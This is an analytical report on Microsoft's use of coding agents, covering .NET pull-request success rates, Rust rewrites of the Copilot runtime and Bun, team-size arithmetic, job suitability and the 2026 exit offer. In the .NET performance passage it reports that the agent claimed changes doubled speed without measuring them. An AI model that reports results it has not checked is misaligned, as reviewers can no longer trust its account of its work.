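The .NET runtime executes programs written for Microsoft's .NET platform. Its repository has about 14 million lines of text, and it runs on systems from Windows to Android and supports most of Microsoft's services. Its maintainers started using GitHub's Copilot coding agent on the day it came out in May 2025. By 22 March 2026, the agent had opened 878 pull requests, each at a maintainer's request. According to Microsoft, the maintainers had merged 535 of these, closed 253 and left 90 open.

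The agent succeeded on 67.9% of its pull requests that had been decided on, compared with 87.1% for Microsoft's own engineers. The agent mostly got smaller and better-defined tasks, so the gap might have been wider on equal work. But a closed pull request was not always a failure. Toub once asked the agent to make .NET reject an odd piece of search syntax. The agent had to alter several existing tests to do this, and when Toub read them he realised that earlier developers had allowed the syntax on purpose. He closed the pull request, but the attempt had saved him hours of investigation. Another 112 pull requests were closed because nobody reviewed them within 30 days.

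Success varied a good deal with the type of task:

| Type of task | Pull requests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Removal and cleanup | 77 | 84.7% |
| Testing | 99 | 75.6% |
| Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) | 86 | 69.7% |
| Bug fixes | 317 | 69.4% |
| Documentation | 52 | 68.1% |
| Updates and upgrades | 44 | 67.4% |
| New features | 131 | 64.5% |
| Performance | 46 | 54.5% |

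The agent did best where the maintainer could specify the result exactly. In one cleanup it removed obsolete conditions from 112 files, although Toub had to tell it to search the whole repository after it missed some. Performance work went worst because the agent would report that a change doubled the speed without measuring it. After engineers connected it to a system that runs benchmarks on dedicated machines, it began to test its own ideas and drop those that failed.

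These results are encouraging for old software, which needs a lot of cleanup, testing and repair. Of the agent's pull requests that were linked to a reported issue, a fifth dealt with an issue that had been open for more than two years. Maintainers had agreed that these issues needed fixing, but nobody had found the time.

### Better instructions

At first, a firewall stopped the agent from downloading the packages it needed, so it couldn't build the runtime or test its own changes. Nobody had written down how to build the runtime either. The maintainers opened the firewall and wrote a file of instructions. The success rate for pull requests was 38.1% before these changes and 69% after them.

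Microsoft concludes that preparation matters more than the AI model. But the lower figure covers at most 24 pull requests, all from May 2025, while the higher one covers ten months in which the AI models improved and maintainers learned which tasks to assign. Still, the monthly rate was already 59% to 70% from June to October, which suggests that preparation accounted for most of the early jump.

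The maintainers had to write down for the agent some things that experienced colleagues take for granted. For example, tests should not check the exact wording of an error message, because .NET translates its messages and such a test would fail on a Japanese computer. Instructions could not help with code meant only for Windows, because the agent ran on Linux and could not compile it. The maintainers usually did that work themselves or used an agent on their own machines.

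### Age and the cost of review

Microsoft compared seven codebases and found no pattern of the agent doing worse in older ones, which suggests that age is not the main obstacle. The agent's success rate was 74.7% in Roslyn, which contains the decades-old C# and Visual Basic compilers, and 64.8% in Aspire, which a team started from scratch in 2023. The highest rates, 79.7% and 77.3%, were in two newer codebases, but these were also the two smallest.

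The codebases differed more in how much human work each merge took. One of those two small codebases is a developer kit for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. The kit dates from spring 2025 and has just over 100,000 lines. The agent's pull requests there received 0.37 review comments per 100 lines, about a tenth of the runtime's 3.73, and the median pull request took 17 hours from start to finish, compared with 50 in the runtime. In the runtime, people added their own commits to 52% of the agent's merged pull requests, about five times as often as they did to a colleague's.

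This attention seems to have worked. The maintainers later reversed three of the agent's 535 merged changes, or 0.6%, compared with 0.8% of all others. But the need for so much attention also meant that a handful of people could not run the project, even with the agent. At least 80 people commented on its pull requests in February 2026 alone, and two experts, one of them Toub, wrote 36% of all the human feedback.

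Models have improved since March 2026, so the agent would probably succeed more often today. The maintainers still have the same reason to review carefully, because a fault in the runtime can affect millions of developers and their customers.

### GitHub's move to Rust

GitHub's rewrite of its Copilot runtime is more recent and closer to the Cowork model, because one engineer, Toub, did most of the work with many agents. The runtime manages an agent's sessions, tools and calls to models, and several other products rely on it, including Microsoft's code editors. The rewrite from TypeScript to Rust took about 14.5 weeks and produced more than 800,000 lines of code.

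According to InfoQ, the team replaced the runtime piece by piece through 128 pull requests, using an interface called N-API to let the old and new code work together. GitHub kept releasing new versions during the work. Agents wrote most of the Rust. For the part that coordinates sessions, according to Downie, 15 agent sessions worked at once, each in its own copy of the code. GitHub's existing end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole program as a user would, ran against the new code throughout.

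The tokens cost roughly $120,000. At the $150 an hour used earlier for an experienced developer, Toub's own time would have cost about $87,000. Toub estimated that the project would previously have taken a whole team a year or two. Five engineers working for one year at the same rate would have cost $1.44 million, so the saving was probably large even after counting his colleagues' time.

GitHub promoted the runtime's move to Rust on X as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Milan Jovanović, who teaches software architecture, calls that headline true in a narrow sense in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026), and admits that he gave his own video a similar one. Toub drove the project, but teammates reviewed the work and built the bindings that let other programs call the runtime. Jovanović also qualifies the gains in speed. In GitHub's benchmarks, the new runtime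 was three to six times faster when it ran as a separate process. The gain rose to six to 21 times when it ran inside another program, but users still had to switch that option on.

He also notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. At 500 lines an hour, fast for careful reading, reading them would have taken one person 40 working weeks, nearly three times as long as the whole project. The team therefore had to rely on tests and selective review, as Cowork's engineers do. It had one advantage over them: the end-to-end tests already existed, so agents could not build their misunderstandings of the new code into them.

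Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, had even stronger tests when it also moved to Rust in 2026, in a change that added more than a million lines. Willison (2026) quotes an account that describes adversarial code review and a test suite with a million assertions, or checks of individual results. When something went wrong, the developers fixed the process that generated the code instead of editing the code by hand. Anthropic's Claude Code has used the new version since June, and hardly anyone noticed the change. The work took about 79 billion tokens, most of them text that the model had already read, at an estimated cost of $165,000. At the same average price, GitHub's $120,000 would have bought about 57 billion tokens.

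Both programs are shared and had users, but neither is old. They show that a few people can replace a large existing program when good tests already describe what it should do. They are weaker evidence about a product like Windows, which includes decades-old code whose authors have left.

### A billion lines of C and C++

Galen Hunt, a senior engineer at Microsoft, wanted to go much further. In a LinkedIn post, he set the goal of eliminating all the company's C and C++ code by 2030, according to reports collected by Tsai (2026). These older languages make it easy to introduce some serious security faults. Hunt's guiding ambition was "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". Microsoft then said that it did not plan to rewrite Windows 11 in Rust with AI.

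The software engineering researcher Arie van Deursen put the amount of code at a billion lines. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, he admires the ambition but calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a codebase of several million lines in months. He worries that board members will want to believe it and will put off work on their old systems while they wait.

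GitHub's project has since weakened part of his objection. Its 800,000 lines in 14.5 weeks come to about 240,000 a month for one main engineer, roughly a quarter of Hunt's target. At that rate, a billion lines would take one engineer about 350 years. A team of 100, which Microsoft could easily afford, would take about three and a half years. The speed of writing code is therefore no longer the main difficulty. But the calculation holds only if all of the old code has tests as good as the Copilot runtime's and somebody can still explain what the code is supposed to do. Where either is missing, van Deursen's warning still applies.

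### How coordination grows with team size

Even if agents could handle any codebase, a company made up of very small teams would still have to coordinate those teams. A group of n people has n(n−1)/2 pairs who might need to talk to each other, so a team of 11 has 55 pairs and a team of 50 has 1,225.

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, made this arithmetic famous in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He argued that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without communicating. Newcomers to a software project need training from people who already understand it, and each one adds more relationships to maintain. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which became known as Brooks's law. He also thought that a system should reflect the ideas of very few minds, and liked a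 proposal for teams of about ten in which one chief programmer did the critical work and the others, including a deputy Brooks called the "copilot", supported him.

Brooks thought small teams were too slow for very large systems, though. OS/360 had taken about 5,000 person-years. He imagined a team of ten, generously assumed that its members were seven times as productive as ordinary programmers, and allowed another factor of seven for easier communication. The team would still have needed ten years. Coding agents could change this conclusion. If they made the team ten times as fast, as Lopopolo estimated for his project at OpenAI, the job would take one year. Lopopolo's team started with an empty repository, so the speedup would probably be smaller for an operating system with existing users, but agents do seem to let a small team build larger systems.

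Microsoft would still have many such systems. Its 223,000 employees would make about 20,000 teams of 11. The table compares teams of 11 with teams of 50, assuming for simplicity that everyone belongs to exactly one team.

| | Teams of 50 | Teams of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 4,460 | About 20,300 |
| Pairs of people in each team | 1,225 | 55 |
| Pairs of people within all teams | 5.5 million | 1.1 million |
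| Pairs of teams | 9.9 million | 205 million |

The last row is an upper limit, because most pairs of teams never need to speak to each other. Still, splitting the same workforce into smaller teams shifts coordination from within teams to between them. Each team is simpler to run, but there are many more boundaries between teams, and people have to agree on what crosses each one. Microsoft could avoid the extra boundaries by keeping 4,460 teams and cutting each to 11 people, but that would leave it with about 49,000 employees. Nadella has said he is open to a workforce of more than 200,000, and at that size small teams would make the boundaries between teams more important.

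### Whether agents reduce coordination

Agents make it easier to work on other people's code. Toub assigned one a subtle bug in a part of .NET's text-search code that he didn't know well. Finding it himself would have taken hours, perhaps a day. The agent found it and proposed a one-line fix, which he reviewed in five minutes. In this way, a team could often fix another team's code itself instead of filing a request and waiting. Written instructions also help, because an agent can read how another team builds and tests its code without interrupting anyone.

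The owners of the code still have to accept the change. Toub recounts in Microsoft that on a flight to Redmond in January 2026, he used his phone to start nine pull requests in the .NET runtime. Each needed at least 30 to 60 minutes of careful review, so in a few hours he created roughly five to nine hours of work for his colleagues. A week later, three were still open despite his reminders. If 20,000 teams could all send one another changes this quickly, the teams that own the most widely used code would have the longest review queues.

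Agents can take over part of that review, as they have at Cowork, but they help less when people disagree about what the software should do. In one case, the coding agent worked through 55 commits and 81 review comments on a change to one of .NET's networking components before the discussion convinced the maintainers that they did not want the feature. The agent reduced the work of writing the code, but the maintainers still had to discuss whether to add the feature. Any team whose product depends on that component would have had an interest in that decision.

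Agents probably reduce coordination over repairs but increase it over shared designs, because people propose more changes when code is easier to write, and those proposals need discussion. The Cowork team needs little of this extra discussion for its own backend, where a few engineers can settle a question among themselves. It would need more if it tried to change Work IQ or Outlook.

### Which codebases suit the model

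To use this model on an existing codebase, a team most needs trusted tests that describe what the software should do. Bun and the Copilot runtime had such tests, which allowed a few people to replace far more code than they could read. Agents also need to be able to build and run the software, as the first weeks of the .NET experiment showed. A company can add both to an old codebase, along with written instructions, but this could take years for Windows because it has to work with an enormous variety of hardware and customer software.

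Clear boundaries between parts of the code also help, because they make parallel work easier and limit the damage a mistake in one part can do elsewhere. Compilers are old but have well-defined inputs and outputs, which may be why the agent did well in Roslyn. Code whose parts depend on one another in undocumented ways is a poor candidate, whether it is old or new.

A team can't easily change how many people and products depend on its code. It can undo a mistake in an internal tool within minutes, but a faulty Windows update may reach millions of computers before Microsoft can withdraw it. Owners of widely shared code therefore have good reason to keep more people reviewing it, however good their agents become.

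Nadella's fourth premise is more convincing for the software factory than for the size of the team. Many of Microsoft's older products could use agents for cleanup, tests, repairs and even complete rewrites, and some already do. But the .NET maintainers used an agent as an extra contributor and kept their large team, and the teams behind Windows and other products that much of the world depends on will probably do the same at first. Teams of about eleven are more plausible for new products and for well-tested components that little other software depends on.

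## Whether the model fits jobs other than software

Most people at Microsoft work outside product development, so Nadella's argument depends heavily on its last premise, that the Cowork team's "level of indirection" will come to all jobs. Even if it does, a sales department could have agents do much of its daily work and still keep all its staff to reach more customers.

### Microsoft's workforce by function

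Microsoft divides its full-time employees into four groups in its annual report, as of 30 June 2026.

| Function | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, including product support, consulting, data centres, manufacturing and distribution | 89,000 | 40% |
| Product research and development | 77,000 | 35% |
| Sales and marketing | 43,000 | 19% |
| General and administration | 14,000 | 6% |

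Only about a third of Microsoft's 223,000 employees develop products. Some of the other 146,000 probably write software too, such as consultants in operations who write it for customers. The total also leaves out contractors. According to Microsoft's *AI-powered agents in action*, the company has given its Copilot assistant to more than 300,000 "employees and vendors", so tens of thousands more people work for Microsoft than the total shows.

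### What made software suitable

Software has four features that suit the Cowork team's model. The product is digital, so an agent can make all of it. A team can run automated tests on hundreds of changes a day at little cost. Engineers can usually undo a bad change by restoring the previous version. The codebase keeps a record of every change, which helps engineers trace faults and gives agents examples to follow.

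Cheap tests probably matter most. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes by hand. If an agent does it instead, the person spends c minutes checking the result and has to redo a fraction f of the tasks. The person then works faster by a factor of

S = T / (c + fT)

If AI does an hour-long task but a person needs 30 minutes to check the result and has to redo one in five, that person gets through only 1.4 times as much work. If automatic tests reduce checking to two minutes and failures to one in twenty, the person gets through 12 times as much. For eleven people to do the work of fifty, checking and redoing could take no more than about 13 minutes per task on average. In many office jobs, checking a document takes nearly as long as writing it.

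### Four jobs at Microsoft

The table gives a rough judgement of how well four jobs meet these conditions.

| Job | Digital output | Cheap automatic tests | Reversible | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing a financial forecast | Yes | For the arithmetic only | Until someone acts on it | Yes |
| Running a data centre | Partly | For some faults | Often | Mostly |
| Closing a sale | Partly | No | Only before the offer goes out | Partly |
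| Handling a personnel dispute | Partly | No | Rarely | Partly, and confidential |

Financial forecasting comes closest to software development because ordinary software can check some of the work within seconds. If an agent fills in a spreadsheet of next quarter's Azure revenue, a program can check that the totals add up and that past figures match the general ledger, the company's master record of its accounts. Nadella wants agents to build on such systems. "My general ledger better be a general ledger," he said in June in *Satya Nadella*, a Latent Space podcast from Microsoft's Build conference. But these checks can't show whether demand will grow by 30% or 40%. Finance staff could test an agent's method on past quarters, but its language model may have learned the real results in training, which would make its forecasts look better than they are. A fair test needs new quarters, so it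 can add only four results a year.

In a data centre, an agent can read alarms and adjust software settings, but a person still has to replace a broken cable. Nadella's best example of agents working outside product development comes from the team that runs Azure's network. He told Latent Space that the team decided its old way of working could not keep up with how fast Microsoft was adding capacity. Its members deal with more than 500 fibre operators, and much of their job is answering emails about cuts and repairs. The team built a system of agents, called Miles, to do this, and told its managers that it needed tokens instead of more staff.

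The network team adopted the same indirect approach as the Cowork team in 2025, before Cowork existed. Its experience shows that a factory can handle work that ends in a physical repair. However, Nadella gave no figures for how quickly faults now get fixed, and the people who built Miles already ran a computer network. A warehouse manager or a recruiter would find it harder to build such a system without engineers' help.

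Sales work is harder to test than code, which a team can run through its tests in minutes. Suppose an account manager wants to renew a bank's Azure contract. Agents can research the bank, draft the proposal and prepare answers to likely objections, but the bank may take months to decide, and may base its decision on a budget cut that nobody at Microsoft knew about. If agents raised the share of deals won from 20% to 22%, Microsoft would need about 6,500 deals handled with agents and another 6,500 without them to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Microsoft also sells through a large network of partners, so its own records may not include the conversations that decided a sale.

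Some parts of the sale are still easy to check. In buckleyPLANET, Buckley suggests writing a standard for the customer emails that Copilot drafts. For example, each email must refer to the right account and make no commitment on price. Software would then check every draft, and a person would read only those that fail. This would prevent some expensive mistakes, but an email can meet the standard and still annoy the customer.

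Personnel disputes meet the conditions least well. Suppose an employee complains that her manager blocked her promotion because she had taken parental leave. An agent could build a timeline from emails and compare her reviews with her colleagues'. Someone would then have to interview her and the manager, decide whom to believe, and choose a remedy both can accept. Two experienced investigators might reach different conclusions, and no test would show which is right. The company can withdraw a formal warning, but it cannot undo the damage to someone's reputation. Some Microsoft employees also have collective bargaining agreements, which often set out how the employer must handle a grievance.

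These four jobs leave out much of the routine work in operations. Microsoft's operations centre processes orders and contracts, sends bills and collects debts. Such work produces digital records, follows written rules and comes in large volumes, so a manager can sample the results and measure the error rate. Nadella gave Orosz a similar example. In the Huxiu version, he says the Xbox team has to make many decisions about large amounts of player feedback, and that a small "decision engine", which returns probabilities, suits this better than asking a large model to work out each case from scratch.

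### Full-stack builders and engineers placed with customers

LinkedIn has gone further than most of Microsoft in changing job descriptions. It merged designers, product managers and front-end engineers (who build the parts of a program that users see) into one discipline called the "full stack builder". Someone in this role might interview users, design a new page and direct the agents that code it. Nadella told Latent Space that people keep their "edge", so a designer is still better at design than the others, but each can take on a wider range of work.

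LinkedIn's reorganisation removes some of the waiting that happens when one specialist hands work to another, but all three roles involved were already part of product development. It therefore suggests the model could spread from programmers to their closest colleagues, but gives little reason to expect the same in sales or personnel. Nadella also expects specialists to remain. He said that even the Excel team now needs people who understand large distributed systems, because the infrastructure for training its agents is so hard to build.

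Employers elsewhere do not seem to value the three roles equally. In *State of the tech job market*, Rachitsky (2026) examined openings at more than 9,000 technology companies and found strong demand for product managers, stalled demand for engineers and record-low demand for designers. This is consistent with agents doing more of the making while people still decide what to make. However, the figures cannot separate the effect of AI from other causes, and a company that merges the roles may also change the job titles it advertises.

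Microsoft is also hiring more forward-deployed engineers, who work directly with customers. Nadella told Orosz that this is one of the fastest-growing technical jobs at Microsoft and in the industry. In the older arrangement, customers dealt first with a salesperson, then with pre-sales staff, technical support and a team that helped them use the product. An engineer on site can hear about a problem in the morning and have agents build something for it by the afternoon. Nadella wants people in the older roles to join the same mentoring programme as software engineers.

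The growth of this job supports part of his claim because it brings the factory closer to sales and support. It also suggests that understanding a customer's problem still takes a person, and that companies want more people who can do that as code gets cheaper.

### Twenty million agents

*Microsoft's CEO imagines 20 million AI agents doing the work* (Abhijith, 2026), published by the technology site Windows Latest in November, reported a much larger change. Its headline mentioned both Nadella's figure of 20 million agents and the exit offer. Nadella had given the figure months earlier on *Possible*, a podcast hosted by LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman. A Chinese version of the conversation came out on 7 June, more than four months before Microsoft announced the offer, so he was not explaining the exits.

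Twenty million agents would be about 90 for each of Microsoft's 223,000 employees, but the figure is uncertain. In the Chinese version, 虎嗅网's *纳德拉谈AI革命* (2026), Nadella asks listeners to imagine 2 million agents running in the background, or about nine per employee, although a summary on the same page mentions tens of millions.

On either figure, Nadella was asking how people could manage so many agents. If an employee with 90 agents divided an eight-hour day equally among them, each would get a little over five minutes. He told Latent Space that even a programmer with a hundred agent sessions faces an "excessive" mental load. He proposes a new kind of workspace, which he calls an agent development environment, where people would give agents large tasks and make small corrections as the work proceeds.

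He also wants every agent to be open to inspection and audit. *You need to give them identities* (Okemwa, 2026) reported his view that companies should give agents identities, as they do employees. In practice, an identity is an account with its own permissions, which lets a company see which agent opened a file and block its access. This would give office work some of the record-keeping that programmers already have.

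The ratio of 90 agents to one employee is of very little use for predicting jobs, because an agent might run all year or exist for the thirty seconds it takes to sort an email, and one employee's task might use dozens of them. Nadella imagined the agents working alongside Microsoft's staff. An estimate of how many people the company needs would have to start from the work those agents complete.

### Results from office work

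There is much more evidence that companies have adopted agents than that they have reorganised around them. Giving Copilot to 300,000 people and the spread of Cowork through the Fortune 500 are both examples of adoption. When the market research firm Kantar gave every employee Copilot, staff created 15,000 agents, according to Microsoft, but that count does not show how many people use the agents or whether anyone's job has changed. Kantar did make some organisational changes, setting up an "agent factory" and giving its head of personnel, Andy Doyle, the title Chief People and Agent Officer.

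*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 companies, some of whom were randomly chosen to get an AI assistant built into their programs for email, meetings and writing. Workers who used it spent about two hours less on email each week, but the researchers found no change in the amount or mix of tasks that people did. The assistant was much less capable than an agent like Cowork, which might have a larger effect. Still, the experiment shows that people can save time with AI for months while their jobs stay the same. Giving the tool to individuals may also have limited what could change, because one person can't redesign a process that involves a whole department.

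Company surveys from early 2026 fit this pattern. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In PwC's *29th Global CEO Survey* (2026), 56% of chief executives said AI had neither raised revenue nor lowered costs, and 12% said it had done both. Most of these executives were describing chatbots and early pilot projects, and both surveys came before Cowork's release. The surveys are evidence that profits lag well behind adoption, but not that agents like Cowork will fail to produce profits.

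Later in the year, companies were still struggling to show the value of their AI projects. Duprey's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Just Revealed 50 Million AI Agents* (2026) reported a warning from the research firm Gartner that companies will scrap many of these projects because their value is unclear. At about the same time, Microsoft began to sell agents for whole companies to use. Until then, most of the attention had gone to agents for individuals, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft thinks it can make agentic AI work for the whole company* (2026).

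Reliability is one obstacle to extending the Cowork team's approach to jobs other than software. Microsoft tested agents on 507 tasks, mostly judging success by whether the resulting records matched the correct ones. It ran each task 20 times, because an agent that succeeds once may fail when it repeats the same work. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each attempt has only a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right. At 99%, the chance is 82%. The AI models with the best average were not always the most consistent. Microsoft advises companies to require human approval for changes that are hard to reverse, which would cover a price offer to a bank or a formal warning to an employee.

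### All jobs or parts of most jobs

A defender of Nadella's claim could argue that companies can create in other jobs the conditions that software already has. The .NET team had to write instructions and open a firewall before its coding agent worked well. A finance or sales department can also write down its standards and keep better records. Much of this material already exists in emails and meeting transcripts. Nadella described asking Copilot to read a week of design meetings and propose changes to a codebase, which would have been very difficult when those discussions existed only in people's memories.

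Jobs also change in ways that are hard to predict. Nadella told Latent Space that if someone in the 1980s had predicted four billion people typing every morning, he would have thought the world needed four billion typists. Instead, typing became a small part of many other jobs. Directing agents could spread in the same way, especially since much office work is what he calls "glue work", such as chasing replies and moving information between systems. He thinks AI is already capable enough for a lot of it. *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 6 December that his essay advised companies to ask "how much intelligence the task is worth" before choosing a model.

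The best reply is that some work has no standard to write down, and a more capable model would not supply one. In the promotion dispute, the company has to decide what is fair, and the employee needs to hear the decision from someone who has listened to her and can answer for it. She would lose part of that if a system stood between them. Responsibility is also a problem in less sensitive jobs. Nadella imagined waking up to find that agents had worked all night under his identity, and asking, "Did I do this work?" An account manager whose agent had promised a discount overnight would have to answer that question for the bank.

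This objection shows that the model doesn't fit all jobs, but even the jobs it doesn't fit could change a good deal. An investigator in a personnel dispute could have agents prepare the timeline, and an account manager could stop writing most routine emails. At Microsoft, the Cowork method is most likely to spread first to order processing, billing, product support and network operations, where results are frequent and fairly easy to check. Sales, personnel and much of finance will probably use many agents too, but the number of people they need will depend more on how many customers, disputes and decisions require a person's attention.

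## How Microsoft is changing its workforce, and why

Nadella argues that Microsoft must arrange its workforce differently. Microsoft was already doing that before he cited the Cowork team as an example. Between April and October 2026 it invited long-serving American employees to retire, eliminated about 4,800 roles and made its exit offer to some 60,000 people. Agents may be one reason, but Microsoft is also spending heavily on data centres, and its workforce grew by more than half between 2019 and 2024. Either of these could lead to job cuts even at a company without software factories.

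### The terms of the exit offer

The Voluntary Exit Offer covers employees in Canada, India, the United Kingdom and the United States at level 70 or below on Microsoft's internal scale. The scale starts at 59 for entry-level staff, according to *Microsoft’s 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers* (John, 2026). Level 70 includes general managers and some vice presidents, but not corporate vice presidents, according to *Microsoft offers buyouts to 60,000 employees, about a quarter of its staff* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft doesn't consider age, length of service or performance. However, the leaders of each business decide whether their teams take part, so two people at the same level in similar jobs may not both get the offer.

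Microsoft has not published a list of participating teams. People familiar with the offer told reporters that it covers AI experiences, Copilot, CoreAI, Windows and Devices, Xbox, finance and human resources. The sales organisation is not taking part, and according to the same reports, marketing, security and quantum computing are also excluded. A Microsoft spokesperson said only that "some" data centre, sales and marketing employees are ineligible. Cowork is one of the Copilot products, so Microsoft may have offered an exit to some of the developers whose way of working Nadella wants others to adopt.

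The package matches Microsoft's standard severance. It includes base pay, healthcare for a fixed period, help finding a new career, and continued vesting, which means that employees keep gaining ownership of previously granted shares after they leave. *Microsoft staff have until 9 December to decide on exit offer* (Ingham, 2026) cites the most detailed account of the American terms, from the financial planning firm Avier Advisors. According to the firm, employees receive two weeks' base pay for every six months of service, with a minimum of eight weeks and a maximum of 39. Their shares vest for another 12 months, and Microsoft cannot rehire them for two years.

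On those terms, an engineer with five years' service and a salary of $180,000 would get 20 weeks' pay, or about $69,000, plus any shares. The number of weeks reaches its maximum after nine years and nine months, so someone with 25 years' service would get no more weeks than someone with ten. Microsoft has not published the British terms.

Avier Advisors gives the deadline for accepting as 11.59 pm Pacific time on 9 December, after which people have seven days to change their minds. The deadline may differ between countries, and the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, reported 1 December for staff in India. Everyone who accepts leaves on 31 December. As of 4 December, Devadasan, in *Microsoft offers exit packages to 60,000 employees*, had only Microsoft's forecast of how many people will leave.

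### From 60,000 offers to 3,000 departures

The 60,000 eligible employees are about 27% of Microsoft's workforce, but the company expects fewer than 5% of them to accept. That would be fewer than 3,000 people, or at most 1.3% of the workforce. The spokesperson told John that similar programmes at other companies attract 3% to 5%. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, also told staff she expected very few to accept.

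Millward estimated a much higher 18,000 departures, or 8% of the workforce, by assuming that the offer would be as popular as the spring retirement programme. That assumption is hard to defend, because the spring programme had richer terms and went to people much closer to retirement. It was open to American employees at senior director level or below whose age and years of service added up to at least 70, according to HCAMag's *Microsoft offers to buy out 7% of its workforce*. About 8,750 people qualified, and more than 30% of them accepted.

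Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s Voluntary Retirement Offer* that those who took the offer would get severance, continued healthcare and faster vesting of their shares. Kanchwala pointed out in *What Are The Details Of The Voluntary Exit Package* that the autumn offer lacks the extended healthcare. That is a serious difference for an American in their fifties, since the public Medicare programme generally starts at 65.

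Microsoft's forecast could still be too low. In 2015 the online shoe retailer Zappos offered severance to employees who did not want to work under its new self-management system, and about 14% of the staff took it within weeks. Zappos was far smaller than Microsoft, and its new system was far stranger, but its example shows that well over 5% of employees can accept such an offer when they dislike where a company is heading.

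The table puts the offer beside Microsoft's two other reductions in 2026.

| | Retirement programme | Layoffs | Voluntary Exit Offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | April | 6 July | 26 October |
| Who decides | The employee | Microsoft | The employee |
| Eligible | About 8,750 | Not applicable | About 60,000 |
| People or roles | Roughly 2,600 to 3,000 people | About 4,800 roles | Under 3,000 people expected |
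| Share of workforce | 1.2% to 1.3% | 2.1% | Up to 1.3% |

This year's departures will total at most about 10,800, a little under 5% of the workforce, and more than half will be voluntary. In 2025 Microsoft cut some 15,000 jobs, all through layoffs.

Total headcount has changed less than any of these figures suggest. Microsoft had 228,000 employees at the end of June 2025 and announced 9,000 job cuts days later, but a year later the total was only 5,000 lower. If all 9,000 left, Microsoft must have hired at least 4,000 people, plus one for each person who resigned or retired that year.

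### How voluntary the offer is

Employees can decline the offer and keep their jobs, and Microsoft has not threatened those who stay. Pressure is also less likely than it may appear because the package matches standard severance, so an employee who fears a layoff gains little by volunteering. If she waits and Microsoft cuts her job in June, she will have earned nearly six more months' salary and should get about the same package, unless the company makes its terms less generous before then.

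The offer is much more attractive to people who were going to leave anyway, since they would otherwise get nothing. If 5% of the eligible employees would have resigned during 2027 without it, all 3,000 expected departures could come from that group. Microsoft would then have paid people to resign earlier without making its workforce much smaller in the long run.

Nadella told Sorkin that the aim was for everyone to feel "they had agency in making choices". The terms support him on this narrow point, but a choice also depends on what happens to those who decline, and Microsoft has offered them little certainty. Nadella would not promise Orosz that everything would stay the same. Coleman, in her July memo announcing the layoffs, warned that other parts of the business would "need to make similar changes". An employee deciding in December therefore knows the terms for leaving, but not how long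 her job would last if she stayed or what it would involve.

Layoffs give employees no choice, and they are harder for the company too. An expert told Fortune (2026) in April that employers often have to assess each person's skills and performance to reduce the risk of lawsuits. A buyout avoids this assessment and spares loyal staff from dismissal, though the same expert still described buyouts as a way to cut jobs. Millward reported, citing GeekWire, that the retirement programme helped Microsoft make fewer layoffs in July.

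The sharpest criticism of Microsoft's claim to offer agency comes from an open letter that employees were circulating in November. According to Kerr's *Joyless and demoralizing* (2026), the letter gained wide attention through a New York Times article of 6 November about the exit offer. It is signed "concerned Microsoft workers", a group that includes current and former staff. Kanchwala's *Working Here Is Joyless & Demoralising* reports that they blame low morale on heavy workloads, repeated reorganisations and the risk that AI will replace them. They also say managers push them to use AI in almost every part of their jobs, often with little training, and that they then spend time fixing poor output and withdrawing features that don't work.

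The signatories want a say in how Microsoft builds and uses AI, and they want the company to stop rewarding or reprimanding people based on how much they use it. Because the letter is anonymous, it is unclear how many of the 223,000 employees agree. The signatories also object to data centre projects, military contracts and the company's climate record, so some may oppose Microsoft's AI strategy for reasons unrelated to their own work.

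The complaint about pressure has some support. Vibes' *Speed at all costs* (2026), a fact-check of the letter that Anthropic's Claude wrote at a user's request, summarises the Times article. The newspaper saw a memo in which Microsoft reduced one employee's stock award, partly for not consistently showing speed and a willingness to experiment, including with AI. Employees also told the Times that pay rises had been unusually small and that those who stayed would have to take on the work of those who left. These accounts come from six anonymous employees and from reactions at staff meetings, so they may not be typical. Vibes also cites a 2025 memo in which Microsoft told its developer tools division that using AI was "no longer optional".

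In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied members of an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it from inside, which he called voice. The distinction helps explain why Nadella and the people who wrote the letter are proposing different remedies. He offers exit, either to another employer or to another team at Microsoft, and they are asking for voice. Hirschman warned that easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. If the employees who are best at spotting bad AI output take the package, Microsoft will lose the judgement its software factories need most.

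The offer is therefore voluntary in that nobody has to take it, and its terms put little financial pressure on employees. But it gives them no say in the changes that may make them want to leave.

### Four explanations

In October, a Microsoft spokesperson denied that AI was the reason for the buyouts, according to OPB's *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to a quarter of its workforce* (2026). Coleman, in *The latest in our company transformation*, wrote that the roles Microsoft eliminated in July "are not being replaced by AI", though she added that AI was changing how work gets done. Nadella went further and linked the exit offer to changes in how teams work. The statements are compatible if AI has changed what Microsoft wants to do without yet doing the departing employees' jobs. But Microsoft sells AI to other employers and has obvious reasons to avoid blaming it for job losses, so its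 denial does little to settle whether AI was the reason for the buyouts.

Outsiders have suggested other causes. Each one predicts a somewhat different pattern of departures and hiring.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Agents let fewer people do the work | Jobs stay empty, and cuts are deepest where agents do most | Few expected departures, spread across many kinds of team |
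| Microsoft wants different skills | Hiring and transfers roughly match departures | More than 4,000 transfers in a year and a fairly stable headcount |
| Spending on data centres squeezes payroll | Broad savings that spare the teams selling or running AI services | Sales and some data centre staff excluded, but small savings |
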